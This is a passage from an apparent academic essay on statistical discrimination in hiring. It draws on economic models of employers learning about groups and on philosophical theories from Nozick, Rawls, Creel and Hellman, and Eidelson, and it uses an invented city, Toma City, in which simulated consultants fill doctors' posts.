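The formula doesn't include the size of the difference in ability, so the Reku's share is about the same whether his chance of high ability is 79 per cent or 79.99 per cent. Either way, the employer tries the Aima first. Detecting failures sooner helps the Reku only a little. Even if the employer could spot low ability immediately, the Reku's share would rise only to 20 per cent, because four times in five the Aima turns out to be good and keeps the job. The Reku's share is smaller when both groups are more likely to have high ability. With p at 0.95 and the same delay, it is 4.5 per cent. Toma City's consultant also settles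 sooner when most people can do the work, but unlike this employer, he underestimates the groups he hasn't tried.

If the two groups were identical, an employer with accurate beliefs would have no reason to start with the Aima. If she tossed a coin, the two workers would have equal expectations. She would do just as well if she habitually started with Aimas, but that would leave the Reku with 18 per cent. Bardhi and colleagues also show that a false belief that the Reku is slightly less promising has the same effect as a tiny real difference.

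Hiding the workers' groups from the employer would equalise their expectations, and she would lose almost nothing. Giving each worker a pass-or-fail interview helps less than one might expect, even if the interview is nearly always right. The Reku goes first only if he passes and the Aima fails, which happens 16 per cent of the time when p is 0.8. Usually both pass, and the employer chooses by the small difference between the groups. A finely graded score can solve the problem because it rarely produces a tie.

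The model assumes that only low-ability workers fail, but Bardhi and colleagues prove that a gap remains when high-ability workers sometimes fail too, as long as failures are rare enough or people care enough about the near future. Their simulations suggest that the gap also remains under a wider range of conditions. The model suits jobs in which employers occasionally learn a lot about a worker at once. It suits call centres and supermarket tills less well, because employers there can measure output continuously.

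### Jobs that reveal successes

In other jobs, unusual successes attract attention, such as when a salesperson lands an enormous account or a researcher makes a discovery. Bardhi and colleagues call these "star jobs". High-ability workers in these jobs produce successes at random moments, while low-ability workers never do.

The employer still starts with the Aima, but now a quiet month counts against him. Her estimate of his ability falls until it reaches her estimate of the Reku's, and from then on she divides the work equally between them. If successes arrive at rate H, and the chances of high ability are p₁ for the Aima and p₂ for the Reku, the Aima's head start lasts

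(1/H) × log[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))].

With chances of 80 and 79 per cent, and H at 0.45 a year, the head start is about seven weeks. With chances of 80 and 79.9 per cent, it is five days. The head start and the Aima's advantage both shrink to nothing as the workers become more alike.

The two workers can still end up with very different careers, because the first to succeed keeps the job for good. The learning process removes the link between group and career, since either worker is now almost equally likely to succeed first. Someone who objects to winner-takes-all careers would still object to this outcome.

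Many jobs reveal both successes and failures. Bardhi and colleagues find that the gap between the groups then depends on which would show up faster. When low ability shows up at least as quickly as high ability, a worker's position improves or stays the same while neither has shown up, and the Reku's share is still 18 per cent. When high ability shows up faster, the gap closes as the groups become more alike. For a fixed difference between the groups, one pattern changes gradually into the other, so a job that reveals successes only slightly faster than failures can still produce a sizeable gap.

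The evidence for this contrast is indirect. Bardhi and colleagues cite research finding that female surgeons in America got fewer referrals than male surgeons of similar ability, and other work that found large racial gaps in pay and employment in low-skill jobs but not in high-skill ones. The second pattern fits the contrast if low-skill work mostly reveals failures, but it could have other causes. Bardhi and colleagues recommend testing the idea by measuring how visible successes and failures are in each occupation.

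### Scarce jobs and flexible wages

With many workers and employers, the Rekus' position depends on how scarce jobs are. Employers first fill every guardian job with an Aima and replace those who fail with untried Aimas. They hire Rekus only when no untried Aimas are left. The table uses the same figures as the pilot example, with 50 Rekus for every 100 jobs and a fixed wage.

| Aimas for every 100 jobs | Time before employers hire any Rekus | Average Reku's expected earnings, as a share of the average Aima's |
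|---|---|---|
| 105 | 7 months | 34 per cent |
| 110 | 17 months | 25 per cent |
| 120 | 4½ years | 7 per cent |
| 125 or more | never | 0 |

If there are 125 Aimas, 100 of them have high ability, which is enough to fill every job permanently. Employers replace the few who fail and never run out of untried Aimas. Bardhi and colleagues prove more generally that inequality increases as either group grows relative to the number of jobs. A recession would therefore hurt both groups and widen the gap between them. In star jobs, by contrast, employers try many people while looking for a success, so they soon reach the Rekus.

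Economists since Becker have argued that flexible wages should solve problems of this kind, because a group that can't find work can offer to work for less. In Bardhi and colleagues' version with flexible wages, each worker's wage is the difference between the value employers expect from him and the value they expect from the least promising person with a job. At the start, there are more Aimas than jobs and they all look the same to employers, so this difference is zero. Aimas and Rekus therefore begin with equal pay of zero, but only Aimas have jobs.

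The Aimas then build a record. After two years without a failure, an Aima's chance of having high ability rises from 80 to 91 per cent, and after five years to 97 per cent, and his wage rises with it. An untried Reku's chance is still 80 per cent. The gap in average earnings widens early in the two groups' careers and narrows slowly later, but it never closes completely if there are more high-ability workers than jobs.

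Even letting workers pay for the chance to prove themselves doesn't help the Rekus. The Aimas value that chance just as much, so they offer the same money and employers still try them first. The workers bid one another down to the lowest wage the rules allow, and the employers keep the difference. Bardhi and colleagues prove this for wage limits that leave the Rekus something to gain from taking part.

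Training could make the inequality even worse. If workers could train before entering a guardian job, the Reku's reward for training would be smaller than the Aima's in the same proportion as his earnings (18 per cent in the pilot example), because he would probably never get to use it. The Aima would therefore train more and become more clearly the better choice. As in Coate and Loury's model, the employer's preference would then help create the difference that justified it. Training could also work in the Reku's favour, since in some equilibria the groups' positions reverse if they start out close enough.

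### What the employers are right about

The airline that hires the Aima pilot knows each worker's chance of high ability throughout. Its belief about the Reku would be just as true if it had hired him first, and nothing it does makes him less able. Toma City's firms are also right that only 40 per cent of Rekus have trained, but this is because the firms all refuse ambiguous results from Rekus. If they all changed their standard, the figure would change too.

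In neither case does the unequal outcome rest on a mistake. Accurate beliefs rule out inequality caused by misjudging a group, but they don't limit the size of the gap. The Rekus' share of the airline's wages depends on how many good candidates there are, how failures come to light and who went first, and it can fall to zero even if no one is wrong about them. Whether being right about a group is enough for an employer to have treated its members justly is a moral question. The answer may differ between the airline, which took the Rekus' abilities as given, and the firms, whose standards discouraged the Rekus from training.

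## The argument that an optimal choice among equals wrongs no one

An airline that tries Aima pilots first and a consultant who keeps hiring Aima doctors can defend themselves in much the same way. They wanted to fill the jobs well, they went by what they knew, and nobody they turned away was a better candidate than the person they hired. Spelled out, the defence has five premises:

1. The selector pursues a legitimate aim, such as filling jobs with people who will succeed.
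2. The selector's beliefs are as accurate as the evidence allows.
3. Before the first choice, no group had a worse chance than another.
4. No candidate has a claim to be preferred to an equal.
5. A loss that breaches nobody's claim is not a wrong.

If these premises are true, a selector who makes the best choice available wrongs no one, however unevenly the jobs are distributed. A critic has to reject a premise, or accept that the selector wronged no one and argue that the outcome is unjust anyway. Pointing out how badly the Rekus did doesn't refute the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on good results.

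### Where the premises come from

The selector's aim is the easiest part of the argument to defend. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) points out that employers may not care about ethnicity or gender as such, but have a legitimate interest in reliable signs of how an applicant will perform. He adds that statistical discrimination need not involve objectionable attitudes, false beliefs or miscalculation.

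Some philosophers go further, and *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes 2014) sets out their views in order to argue against them. Larry Alexander thinks using a proxy, such as group membership, is intrinsically benign unless it disguises hostile bias. Richard Arneson thinks discrimination is wrongful only when it stems from unjustified hostility or faulty beliefs about a kind of person, so on his account a selector with neither does nothing wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sees no intrinsic objection to statistical discrimination and thinks there may be a case for it when an employer aims to hire the best qualified efficiently.

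These views fit groups that differ. In Scholes's main example, an employer drops two smokers from a list of twelve good candidates after reading that smokers are less productive on average. Being a Reku doesn't predict performance, so the consultant can't simply use this defence. Another of Scholes's examples is closer to the Toma City case. An employer sorts CVs by college, accepting graduates of the good colleges she knows and rejecting graduates of the bad ones. She also rejects everyone from foreign colleges she has never heard of, although they may be just as good on average.

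A well-known defence of racial profiling by the police also depends on a real difference between groups. Risse and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Racial Profiling*, assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that stopping or searching them more often reduces crime. They argue that, on those assumptions, police use of race can under certain conditions be fair and violate nobody's rights. They think most of the harm that profiling seems to cause comes from racism elsewhere in society, and they call this harm "expressive". If either assumption fails, they consider profiling plainly illegitimate. They also doubt that their argument applies directly to employment, because security is a public good and employers can usually find out much more about each person.

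Risse and Zeckhauser offer the consultant little help, because the groups in Toma City don't differ and the loss to a Reku who is denied a medical career doesn't depend on older injustices. Risse and Zeckhauser's definition of wrongful discrimination also covers effects, not just intentions. It includes arrangements that keep a group at a disadvantage by denying it positions, such as the exclusion of women from occupations for which gender was irrelevant.

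It is reasonable, however, to ask the consultant for less justification than the police, at least for a single vacancy. An officer can leave an innocent driver alone and needs a reason not to. But a consultant with four applicants for one job has to disappoint three of them, and choosing an Aima causes no more disappointment than choosing a Reku.

### Following the evidence and being right

The premise about beliefs requires only that the selector follow the evidence. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) explain why requiring more would be odd. They consider a lender who adopts a screening tool that good evidence supports but that works badly. A duty to use only tools that really work would have required this lender to act against the evidence. Any duty lenders have here must therefore depend on the evidence available to them, though Creel and Hellman go on to deny that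 lenders have such a duty at all.

A selector can meet this standard and still be badly wrong about the groups it has neglected. After ten Aima successes, the simulated consultant's 92 per cent estimate for Aimas is based on the record, but its 50 per cent estimate for Rekus is only a starting guess, and no evidence supports it over the true figure of 90 per cent.

The record contains some evidence about Rekus that this consultant ignores, because ten successes in a row suggest that the jobs are easy as well as that Aimas are good at them. A more careful consultant might start by thinking that the four groups are as likely to share one success rate as to have separate rates. Ten Aima successes are equally probable either way, so they don't change those odds. The estimate for Rekus is then the average of 92 per cent, if the rate is shared, and 50 per cent, if it isn't, which is 71 per cent.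 That is much closer to the truth, but a consultant who cares only about the next hire will still choose an Aima.

The human players often did not meet the standard. Participant 153, for example, had no evidence for rating Rekus as neither warm nor competent. A defender can reasonably exclude such players and defend only selectors who reason well. Failing to look for evidence may also be a fault, but it differs from misreading the evidence one has.

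Suppose the consultant learns that the groups are equal. Hiring only Aimas is still optimal, but so is hiring only Rekus or drawing lots, so the aim of filling jobs well no longer gives the consultant a reason to prefer Aimas. A consultant who still prefers them must be acting out of habit, convenience or dislike. This is awkward for the defender, because the consultant had a reason to prefer Aimas only while wrong about the Rekus, and that reason was false.

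The best reply is that something has to break a tie, and habit is no worse than a coin toss. But the defence then depends very little on accuracy and mostly on whether the Rekus had a fair chance at the start and whether they have a claim to anything more.

### One draw or forty

Suppose one person from each group applies for each of forty jobs, and the selector knows that the groups are equal. The selector could draw lots separately for every job, or draw lots once and give all forty to the winning group. Toma City's process falls between the two. The table shows this process for a Thompson sampler in the simple case where every hire succeeds.

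| Procedure | Expected jobs for each group | Average result, most to least favoured | Chance that a given group gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw for each job | 10 | 13, 11, 9, 7 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 10 | 21, 11, 6, 2 | 7 per cent |
| One draw for all forty jobs | 10 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 75 per cent |

All three procedures are fair ex ante, since no group can expect more than another before the process starts, but they are very different ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2018) draw a similar distinction in welfare economics between consulting people's preferences before uncertainty is resolved and consulting them afterward. If groups cared only about the number of jobs they could expect, they would be indifferent between the three procedures beforehand, and a society that followed those preferences would be indifferent too.

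The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that chances matter in their own right. He compared giving a good outright to one of two people with tossing a coin for it. Total expected welfare is the same either way, but a fair-minded person might prefer the coin because it gives both people a "fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* quotes Diamond's phrase in discussing aversion to ex ante inequality. His argument counts against a consultant who decrees at the outset that Aimas will be the doctors, but not against a single draw, which gives every group a fair shake.

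A defender of the single draw can add that it treats individuals no worse than forty draws would. If each of the 160 applicants applies only once, both procedures give everyone a one-in-four chance beforehand and leave 120 people without jobs. They differ only in whether the losers belong to the same groups. Hinsch assumes that persons, not groups, are the primary source of moral claims. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to say which person the single draw treats unfairly.

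The person most likely to be wronged is a Reku who applies for the fortieth job. If the Aimas won the draw a year ago, she has no chance when she applies. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that a lottery is fair because it gives each person an equal chance, which stands in for an equal claim to the good. This Reku had no claim when the draw took place, so the draw gave her no such chance, unless a chance given to her group counts as a chance given to her.

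The defender may reply that old draws often bind newcomers. If a town drew lots to decide which of two districts would get a hospital, a family that later moved to the losing district couldn't demand a new draw. But that is because moving a hospital is expensive and people have made plans around it. A selector who knows the groups are equal can easily draw again for every job. One who doesn't know this may see a new draw as a risk, but that fear rests on a false belief about the Rekus. It would therefore be hard to justify binding later applicants to the first result without relying on a false belief.

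Early luck in Toma City is also only a rough substitute for a draw. Saunders argues that suspected bias in a "natural" lottery can be a reason to prefer one that people set up deliberately. Bias is reasonable to suspect in some of the language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which seemed to have preferences before the games began.

### Which selectors meet the conditions

The simulations and market models leave out dislike of any group, so every selector in them has a legitimate aim. They differ in what the selectors believe and in how the groups start out.

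| Selector | Do its beliefs follow the evidence? | Are they right about the neglected group? | Do the groups start with equal chances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultant in Toma City | Yes, given a starting guess of 50 per cent | No | Yes |
| Komiyama and Noda's firms | Nearly | No, while the early error lasts | No, the minority is more likely to lose out |
| Lepage's employers | Yes | No, if a bad start ended their hiring | No, lasting errors mostly count against group B |
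| Coate and Loury's firms | Yes | Yes, about how many have trained | Only if chance settled the firms' first beliefs |
| Bardhi and colleagues' employer | Yes | Yes | Only if she tosses a coin to decide whom to try first |

The defence is strongest for Coate and Loury's firms and for the airline, whose beliefs are accurate, provided that chance decided which group would do well.

Coate and Loury's firms are not choosing between equals, because more Aimas than Rekus have trained by the time the firms see the candidates. Defending the firms therefore requires a further premise, that a firm may prefer the candidate more likely to be trained even when the firms' own standards created that difference. The airline's defence does not need this premise if its two untried pilots are equally promising, so a critic of the airline has to argue about what claims the pilots have.

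### A claim to the job and a claim to a chance

Creel and Hellman give the fullest support for the premise that candidates have no claim to be preferred to their equals. They imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in their sense because another rule would serve the manager's aims better. They argue that this alone doesn't wrong the rejected applicants. Such a complaint would assume that the manager owes it to them to pursue her own interests efficiently, and nobody has a general duty of that kind. The case would be different if she had promised to use particular criteria, because she would then be breaking her word.

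They give much the same answer to applicants who say an employer should treat like cases alike. People are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tool that picks one good widget-maker and rejects another is merely worse at finding them than it could be, so the complaint is again about inefficiency.

This second answer doesn't work for Toma City. A consultant who always hires Aima doctors does as well as anyone could, and a more accurate selection rule might still hire no Rekus. If the Rekus have a complaint about unequal treatment, it can't really be about inefficiency.

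John Broome offers a way to state that complaint. In passages quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he holds that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, and that people who all get the same amount have been treated perfectly fairly, even if they get nothing. Leaving the doctor's post empty would be fair in this sense, but the city needs a doctor. When a good can't be divided, Broome recommends a lottery, because a chance of getting it partly satisfies each person's claim. A Reku could then accept that she has no right to be preferred to an equally good Aima, and still claim the same chance of getting the post.

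The defender's best answer is that most applicants have no claim on a job. If an employer owes the post to nobody, there are no claims for a lottery to satisfy. This is convincing for a family bakery that hires a friend's son, but less so for the mayor of Toma City, who acts for all four peoples and presumably owes them some fairness in filling the city's vacancies.

Creel and Hellman make an exception for race. They hold that an employer who refuses a qualified applicant because of her minority race wrongs her, even though using race as a proxy is sometimes rational. A Reku's complaint may therefore depend on whether being a Reku is more like wearing the wrong shoelaces or more like belonging to a racial minority. At the first vacancy it is closer to wearing the wrong shoelaces, because the groups are invented and have no history. It becomes less like that as the consultant's choices give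 the groups a history.

### Just steps from a just start

The premise that a loss wrongs someone only if it breaches a claim of theirs is close to a definition. But even if no single hire wrongs anyone, showing that the resulting city is just requires another argument.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point, whatever it looks like in the end. He imagines a society whose distribution everyone accepts. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The fans were free to spend their money as they liked, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick sees no point at which injustice could have entered. A defender of the selection rule can describe forty fair hires in the same way.

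This defence may justify more than the defender wants, because in Nozick's theory the justice of a voluntary exchange doesn't depend on the motives behind it. The defence would protect a private employer who avoided Rekus out of dislike as well as one who stuck with what worked. Someone who thinks the first employer wrongs the Rekus must believe that people have claims beyond those Nozick allows. His argument also requires a just starting distribution. Toma City may have had one, but the American labour market didn't, and Nozick held that past injustices should be rectified.

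John Rawls argued that fair transactions do not guarantee a just society. Even if a society starts out just and each later agreement looks fair on its own, the combined results are likely to undermine the conditions that made the agreements fair. If a few families accumulate great wealth, for example, children with the same talent and willingness to work no longer have the same prospects. Rawls concluded that society needs rules to preserve those conditions, such as inheritance taxes and guarantees of equal access to education, as well as rules for individual transactions.

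Rawls compared these background rules to the draft in professional sport. Teams choose new players in reverse order of the previous season's standings, so the champions choose last, though nobody thinks they cheated. The rule exists because if winning made the next win easier, the league would soon stop offering decent games.

In Toma City, evidence in the Aimas' favour accumulates, rather than wealth. Rawls's argument still applies, because each hire in a series can be unobjectionable while the series leaves later applicants with unequal prospects. It applies more directly to the firms in Coate and Loury's model, because their standards also affect how many Rekus train.

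Nozick objected that maintaining a preferred pattern of distribution would require continual interference in people's lives. Rawls replied that background rules are public and their effects foreseeable, so people can account for them in their plans, as they do with ordinary taxes.

Rawls's view also gives individual selectors some protection from blame. He proposed a division of labour in which institutions maintain background justice, leaving individuals and firms free to pursue their own permissible ends. Where such institutions exist, an employer could follow the rules and hire whoever looked best. Where they are missing, society is at least partly at fault. A critic who adopts Rawls's argument can therefore agree that the consultant wronged no one, but not that this settles whether the city is just.

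### Whether separate choices cancel out

Where many employers make choices like the consultant's, a defender may hope that their different favourites cancel out. Suppose that 100 employers of equal size each settle at random on one of the four groups. Each group can then expect to be the favourite of 25 employers, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 4.

Rekus turned away by one employer would need four applications on average to find another that favoured them, and so would members of every other group. If all 100 employers share one system, they all favour the same group.

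Each group can expect 25 favourable employers either way, just as it could expect ten jobs from one draw or from forty. But the difference now matters to individuals as well as groups, because people looking for work usually apply more than once. Suppose that each person applies to ten employers and gets an offer from every one that favours her group. She can expect 2.5 offers under both arrangements, but her chance of getting none is 6 per cent if the employers choose separately and 75 per cent if they share a system. The defender could say that the same number must go without whatever happens when people apply only once, but that isn't true when they apply to several employers.

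Even when employers choose separately, their favourites balance out across groups only if there are many employers. With ten employers, each group is still the favourite at 25 per cent of them on average, but the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, compared with 4 for 100 employers. If half of the 100 employers share a system and the rest choose separately, one group will be the favourite at about 62 employers and each of the others at about 13. A city-wide balance is also little use to a Reku who lives in a town with one large employer and can't afford to move.

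Errors must also be as likely to favour one group as another. Komiyama and Noda's firms fail this test because they share one mistaken record, and Lepage's employers fail it because their underestimates last longer than their overestimates. The managers' errors at the American retailer didn't cancel out either.

Risse and Zeckhauser defend unequal burdens by appealing to another kind of evening-out. One of their conditions is that different public goods burden different people, in a way that benefits society overall. If people don't accept that this condition holds, Risse and Zeckhauser think it can be enough that the burdened group still gains from the good in question or is compensated. A Reku shut out by a shared system might gain from having competent doctors in the city. But she would have gained just as much if some of those doctors had been Rekus, so the benefit doesn't explain why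 her group should bear the loss.

### One selection system for many employers

Creel and Hellman believe that one arbitrary employer wrongs nobody, but that the moral position changes when many employers rely on the same system, because it can then reject the same person almost everywhere. Losing access to most jobs or loans seriously damages a person's life. It may, for instance, leave them without real freedom or place them at the bottom of a social hierarchy. Creel and Hellman therefore argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary system has none. Even a system that serves employers well may lack sufficient justification, because that benefit may not outweigh the harm.

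They think such exclusion is a practical risk. They cite a 2021 report that over a third of the Fortune 100 used the same company's candidate screener. Breaking up a monopoly might not prevent this exclusion, because systems trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. If the few graduates of one college in a data set happened to be poor employees, several supposedly independent systems might all learn to reject that college's graduates.

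Their remedy is to add randomness. Two screening models might be equally accurate, but one overlooks a qualified applicant, Alice, and the other overlooks Juan, who is equally qualified. If every firm uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each firm's system picks one of the two models at random for every application, Alice and Juan each miss about half their chances, and the firms lose nothing. Toma City would also lose nothing if a shared system drew lots among the groups for each vacancy.

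Kearns and colleagues object that critics could accuse any imperfect system of unfairness if they may define a group after the fact as the people it got wrong. Creel and Hellman reply that misclassifying such people once isn't unfair, and that they object to misclassifying the same people repeatedly. The Rekus' case doesn't need this reply, because anyone could have defined their group before the first vacancy opened.

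It is harder to say who owes the justification. An employer that uses the shared system can point out that it is responsible for one refusal in a hundred, and that leaving the system would barely help the Rekus. Creel and Hellman don't show that each such employer wrongs the applicant, and they propose remedies for the system as a whole. A defender of the argument can therefore accept most of what they say about scale and still conclude that the single employer wrongs no one.

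Hinsch also thinks scale matters. He calls a lone employer's rejection of a well-qualified woman objectionable and unfair, but doesn't think it is the specific wrong of discrimination, because she could easily find work elsewhere. It would be very different if nearly every employer rejected her.

In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, which discusses the police, Mogensen argues that it is unfair in itself to judge people statistically by traits that society ascribes to them, such as race. He considers this a minor wrong that good reasons can easily outweigh, but one that becomes much more serious when it is part of a larger pattern of similar acts with a very bad result. On this view, even a single employer's choice wrongs someone a little if it is based on race, whereas Creel and Hellman think an isolated arbitrary choice wrongs nobody.

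If his view extends to hiring and to groups like the Rekus, the consultant has less excuse than a police force whose profiles are accurate. Accurate profiling might prevent crime, but passing over the Rekus brings the city no additional successes to offset even a minor wrong.

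## Whether the person passed over is wronged

Suppose a Weki applies for a doctor's post in Toma City. Ten Aima doctors have succeeded there. The consultant has tried only one Weki doctor, who failed by chance, and he now gives the post to an Aima. If he began with a guess of 50 per cent for each group's success rate, his estimates are now 92 per cent for Aimas and 33 per cent for Wekis, although the true rate is 90 per cent for both.

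Theories of discrimination give different answers depending on the details of the case. In the simplest version, this is the applicant's first refusal. In another, it is her hundredth, because ninety-nine other employers have used the same record to turn her down. In a third, no Weki has ever worked as a doctor, and the consultant turns her down for an Aima only because Aimas have a record and Wekis don't.

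### The claim to be treated as an individual

The applicant's most natural complaint is that the consultant judged her by what another Weki did. An article by Philosophie.ch (2022) sums up this kind of complaint as "you don't know me!" It discusses a woman who mistakes Franklin, a Black historian, for a member of staff. She relies on one of many facts about him and has no evidence about him in particular.

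The usual objection is that all prediction works this way. Nobody can predict how a doctor will perform except by comparing her with others who share some trait, such as a degree or a good reference. Michael Levin, who defended racial profiling, wrote that people "must always be judged by the classes to which they belong". Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, rejects Levin's conclusion but agrees that a general ban on judging people by group would be absurd. A lost five-year-old in a grocery shop who expects help from someone in uniform is judging by group, and she does nothing wrong.

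Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version of the claim avoids this absurdity. On his definition, a selector treats someone as an individual if he uses all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. The consultant in the original game can easily pass this test, because he knows nothing about applicants except their group. In real hiring the applicant would have a CV, and a consultant who didn't read it would fail the test.

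To use all the information, the consultant must also consider that the groups may share one success rate, which he might at first think as likely as not. After ten Aima successes, a Weki failure is six times more probable if the rates are separate than if they are shared. After seeing that failure, he would estimate the Weki success rate at 41 per cent instead of 33. The Aima still gets the post, so a Weki applicant could persuade him to use all the information and be no better off.

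Beeghly doubts that the test explains why anything is wrong. If Fatima picks a cup from her cupboard without considering everything she could know about it, she fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody objects. Some further value must explain why we owe this treatment to people and not to cups. The test also excuses too much. A man raised in a closed sect may think vile things about gay protesters as his bus passes them, even though he has used all the information he could reasonably get. Beeghly notes that Lippert-Rasmussen himself does not think failing to treat someone as an individual is wrong in itself.

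Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, adds a further value, respect for autonomy. People partly make themselves through their choices, so judging someone while ignoring those choices is like judging an artwork while ignoring what the artist did with the materials. A selector must therefore give reasonable weight to the available evidence of what a person has made of her life. This still allows generalising, as Eidelson (2013) had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals*. An inference from race is disrespectful in this way only when it displaces evidence of the person's own choices. One of his examples is an employer who rejects an applicant over a criminal record despite obvious signs of rehabilitation.

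The Weki applicant's years of medical training are evidence of this kind. A consultant who lets a stranger's failure outweigh that training without properly considering it disrespects her, but one who gives it reasonable weight and still prefers the Aima applicant does not. Eidelson also requires that predictions about a person's choices not disparage her capacity to make them. A consultant would breach this condition by thinking Wekis incapable of choosing to work hard, but not by merely expecting them to have a lower success rate.

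Respect sometimes requires paying attention to a person's group, for example when referees describe equally good Aimas and Wekis differently. Eidelson makes this point about college admissions, where bias distorts some of the usual indicators.

Neither Lippert-Rasmussen's test nor Eidelson's conditions distinguish the hundredth refusal from the first, because they concern how a selector handles the evidence about the current applicant. Beeghly considers whether we treat someone *merely* as a token of a type when our view of them resists change over time, which might distinguish the two. A greedy consultant would revise his estimate if a Weki succeeded, but he never hires one, so in practice his view stays fixed. Beeghly thinks such resistance is at most part of the explanation, since a demeaning judgement can wrong someone even if the person making it would later have changed his mind.

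### Disrespect without contempt

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson argues that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because it manifests disrespect for the personhood of those it disfavours. The consultant feels no contempt for Wekis, but neglect can be disrespectful too. Someone can disrespect an applicant without disliking her by not bothering to read her file. Still, it is hard to find disrespect in a consultant who has read everything, weighed it fairly and chosen the Aima.

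Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, is more lenient still. He works within a morality of rights that he doesn't ultimately accept, and there he condemns only discrimination that comes from hostility or faulty beliefs. Whether the consultant wrongs anyone therefore depends on what makes a belief faulty. An estimate of 33 per cent is far from the truth, but it is a reasonable inference from one failure and a neutral starting guess. Arneson's phrase "unwarranted animus or prejudice" suggests that by a faulty belief he means a badly reasoned one. If so, a consultant who reasons well wrongs nobody.

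Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that whether an act is permissible is independent of the intention behind it, which is a problem for any theory that depends on attitudes. In an example Arneson uses to explain her view, a man gives his wife what he thinks is poison, but it is the medicine she needs to survive. Giving it to her is the right thing to do, however wicked he is. By the same reasoning, a contemptuous consultant and a well-meaning one who refuse the same applicant do the same thing, so contempt can't make a refusal wrong. Arneson replies that we can also judge an act and its motive together. That seems fair, since both consultants deny the applicant the post but only the contemptuous one insults her.

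Deborah Hellman's earlier account, set out in 2008, does not depend on attitudes. As Scholes explains it, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on the social context and the selector's power over them. The consultant has that power, but Toma City's peoples are invented, so there is no social context to give refusing a Weki a meaning that refusing an Aima would lack. That may have changed by the hundredth refusal, if people in the city have come to see Wekis as unfit for medicine.

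Scholes also describes Sophia Moreau's account, on which people should be free to pursue important opportunities without having to treat traits such as sex or skin colour as drawbacks. A person can be denied this freedom without contempt or a history of mistreatment, so the applicant might have a complaint the first time she is refused. But the account covers only traits on which nobody should be evaluated, and someone who thinks that being a Weki is like having attended an unfamiliar college will not count it among them.

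Philosophers disagree about whether a group needs any social standing before selectors can discriminate against it. Thomsen (2011), in *We Will Find the Black Man Who Did This*, holds that even groups formed a moment ago by sending people to opposite sides of a room can be a basis for discrimination. Whether it is wrong is a further question, and he argues that disrespect can't explain why it would be. In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen concentrates on socially salient groups and holds that wrongful discrimination is wrong primarily because of its harmful effects.

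Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a modified form of Eidelson's theory to automated decisions. He concludes that disadvantaging a group without socially salient traits may not be objectionable, and that in some limited cases algorithmic discrimination may be morally neutral if it stays secret. Secrecy would do little to excuse the ninety-nine employers who share a record of Weki doctors. It might prevent a stigma, but the applicant would still be unemployed, and Sahlgren counts material harm too.

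### Unreasonable burdens

Hinsch cares more about what a refusal does to the applicant than about what it expresses. He defines discriminatory practices as those that track personal characteristics and impose unreasonable burdens on people who have them. The group need not have suffered before, or even be recognised as a group. Hinsch thinks this is especially important for computer scoring, which can sort people into very specific groups that nobody had noticed. His definition therefore covers the Wekis from the start.

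A burden can be unreasonable because the prediction behind it is too poor to justify it. Hinsch holds that estimates based on too little information are bound to be somewhat unfair, and one doctor provides very little information. If the consultant treats his 33 per cent estimate as a prediction that Wekis will fail, he will be wrong about nine in ten of them.

Toma City shows a weakness in Hinsch's formal test of fair procedure, which is whether predictions are equally reliable for every group. The consultant predicts failure only for Wekis, so there is no Aima figure to compare. Suppose he also predicted failure for an occasional Aima, for no reason. Those predictions would be wrong nine times in ten, like his predictions for Wekis. His predictions of failure would then be equally reliable for both groups, even though nearly everyone he misjudged would be a Weki. The consultant does clearly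 fail Hinsch's second requirement, that predictions should be reasonably accurate whatever the group.

A burden can also be unreasonable because it is too heavy for what anyone gains by it. One refusal is a light burden if there are other posts to apply for, but a hundred refusals are a heavy one. If every employer drew lots among four equally good applicants, the chance of someone losing a hundred times running would be about one in three trillion. The shared record makes so many refusals normal for a Weki who wants to be a doctor. She loses a medical career, and employers gain nothing, because Aimas are no more likely to succeed.

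Hinsch adds that the same refusal burdens some people more than others, so a reasonable average burden isn't enough. He leaves the limit to informed common sense and a fair political process, so we can't determine from his account whether the burden became unreasonable at the tenth refusal or the fiftieth.

In a shared system, it is hard to say which employer wrongs the applicant. Hinsch traces the wrong of discrimination to the cumulative effects of unfair practices, so the applicant can justifiably complain about how employers treat Wekis even if the last employer behaved no worse than the first.

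When the consultant refuses her out of ignorance, he doesn't predict that she will fail. A single refusal of this kind is again a light burden, but if many employers refuse her this way, their refusals will be even harder to justify than if they could point to one failure.

### Generalising from a record of one's own making

The consultant can truthfully say that every Weki doctor in Toma City has failed. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, explains how a belief in an accurate statistic can be flawed. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unstated, of the circumstances in which it will hold. If that idea is wrong, the person will make mistakes about new cases. Coate and Loury's firms would make this mistake if they expected just as few Rekus to train under a different standard.

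Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, argue for a stricter condition, that we aren't justified in extending a pattern about a social group to new cases until we can explain why it holds. Copper expands when heated under almost any conditions. But if every man we've met in a room is a third son, we shouldn't expect the next one to be, unless perhaps a society for third sons has booked the room. Patterns involving social groups depend on background conditions that can change, and people's expectations can help produce them. A policy can create the data its supporters use to defend it, much as the consultant's neglect of Wekis keeps their record at one failure.

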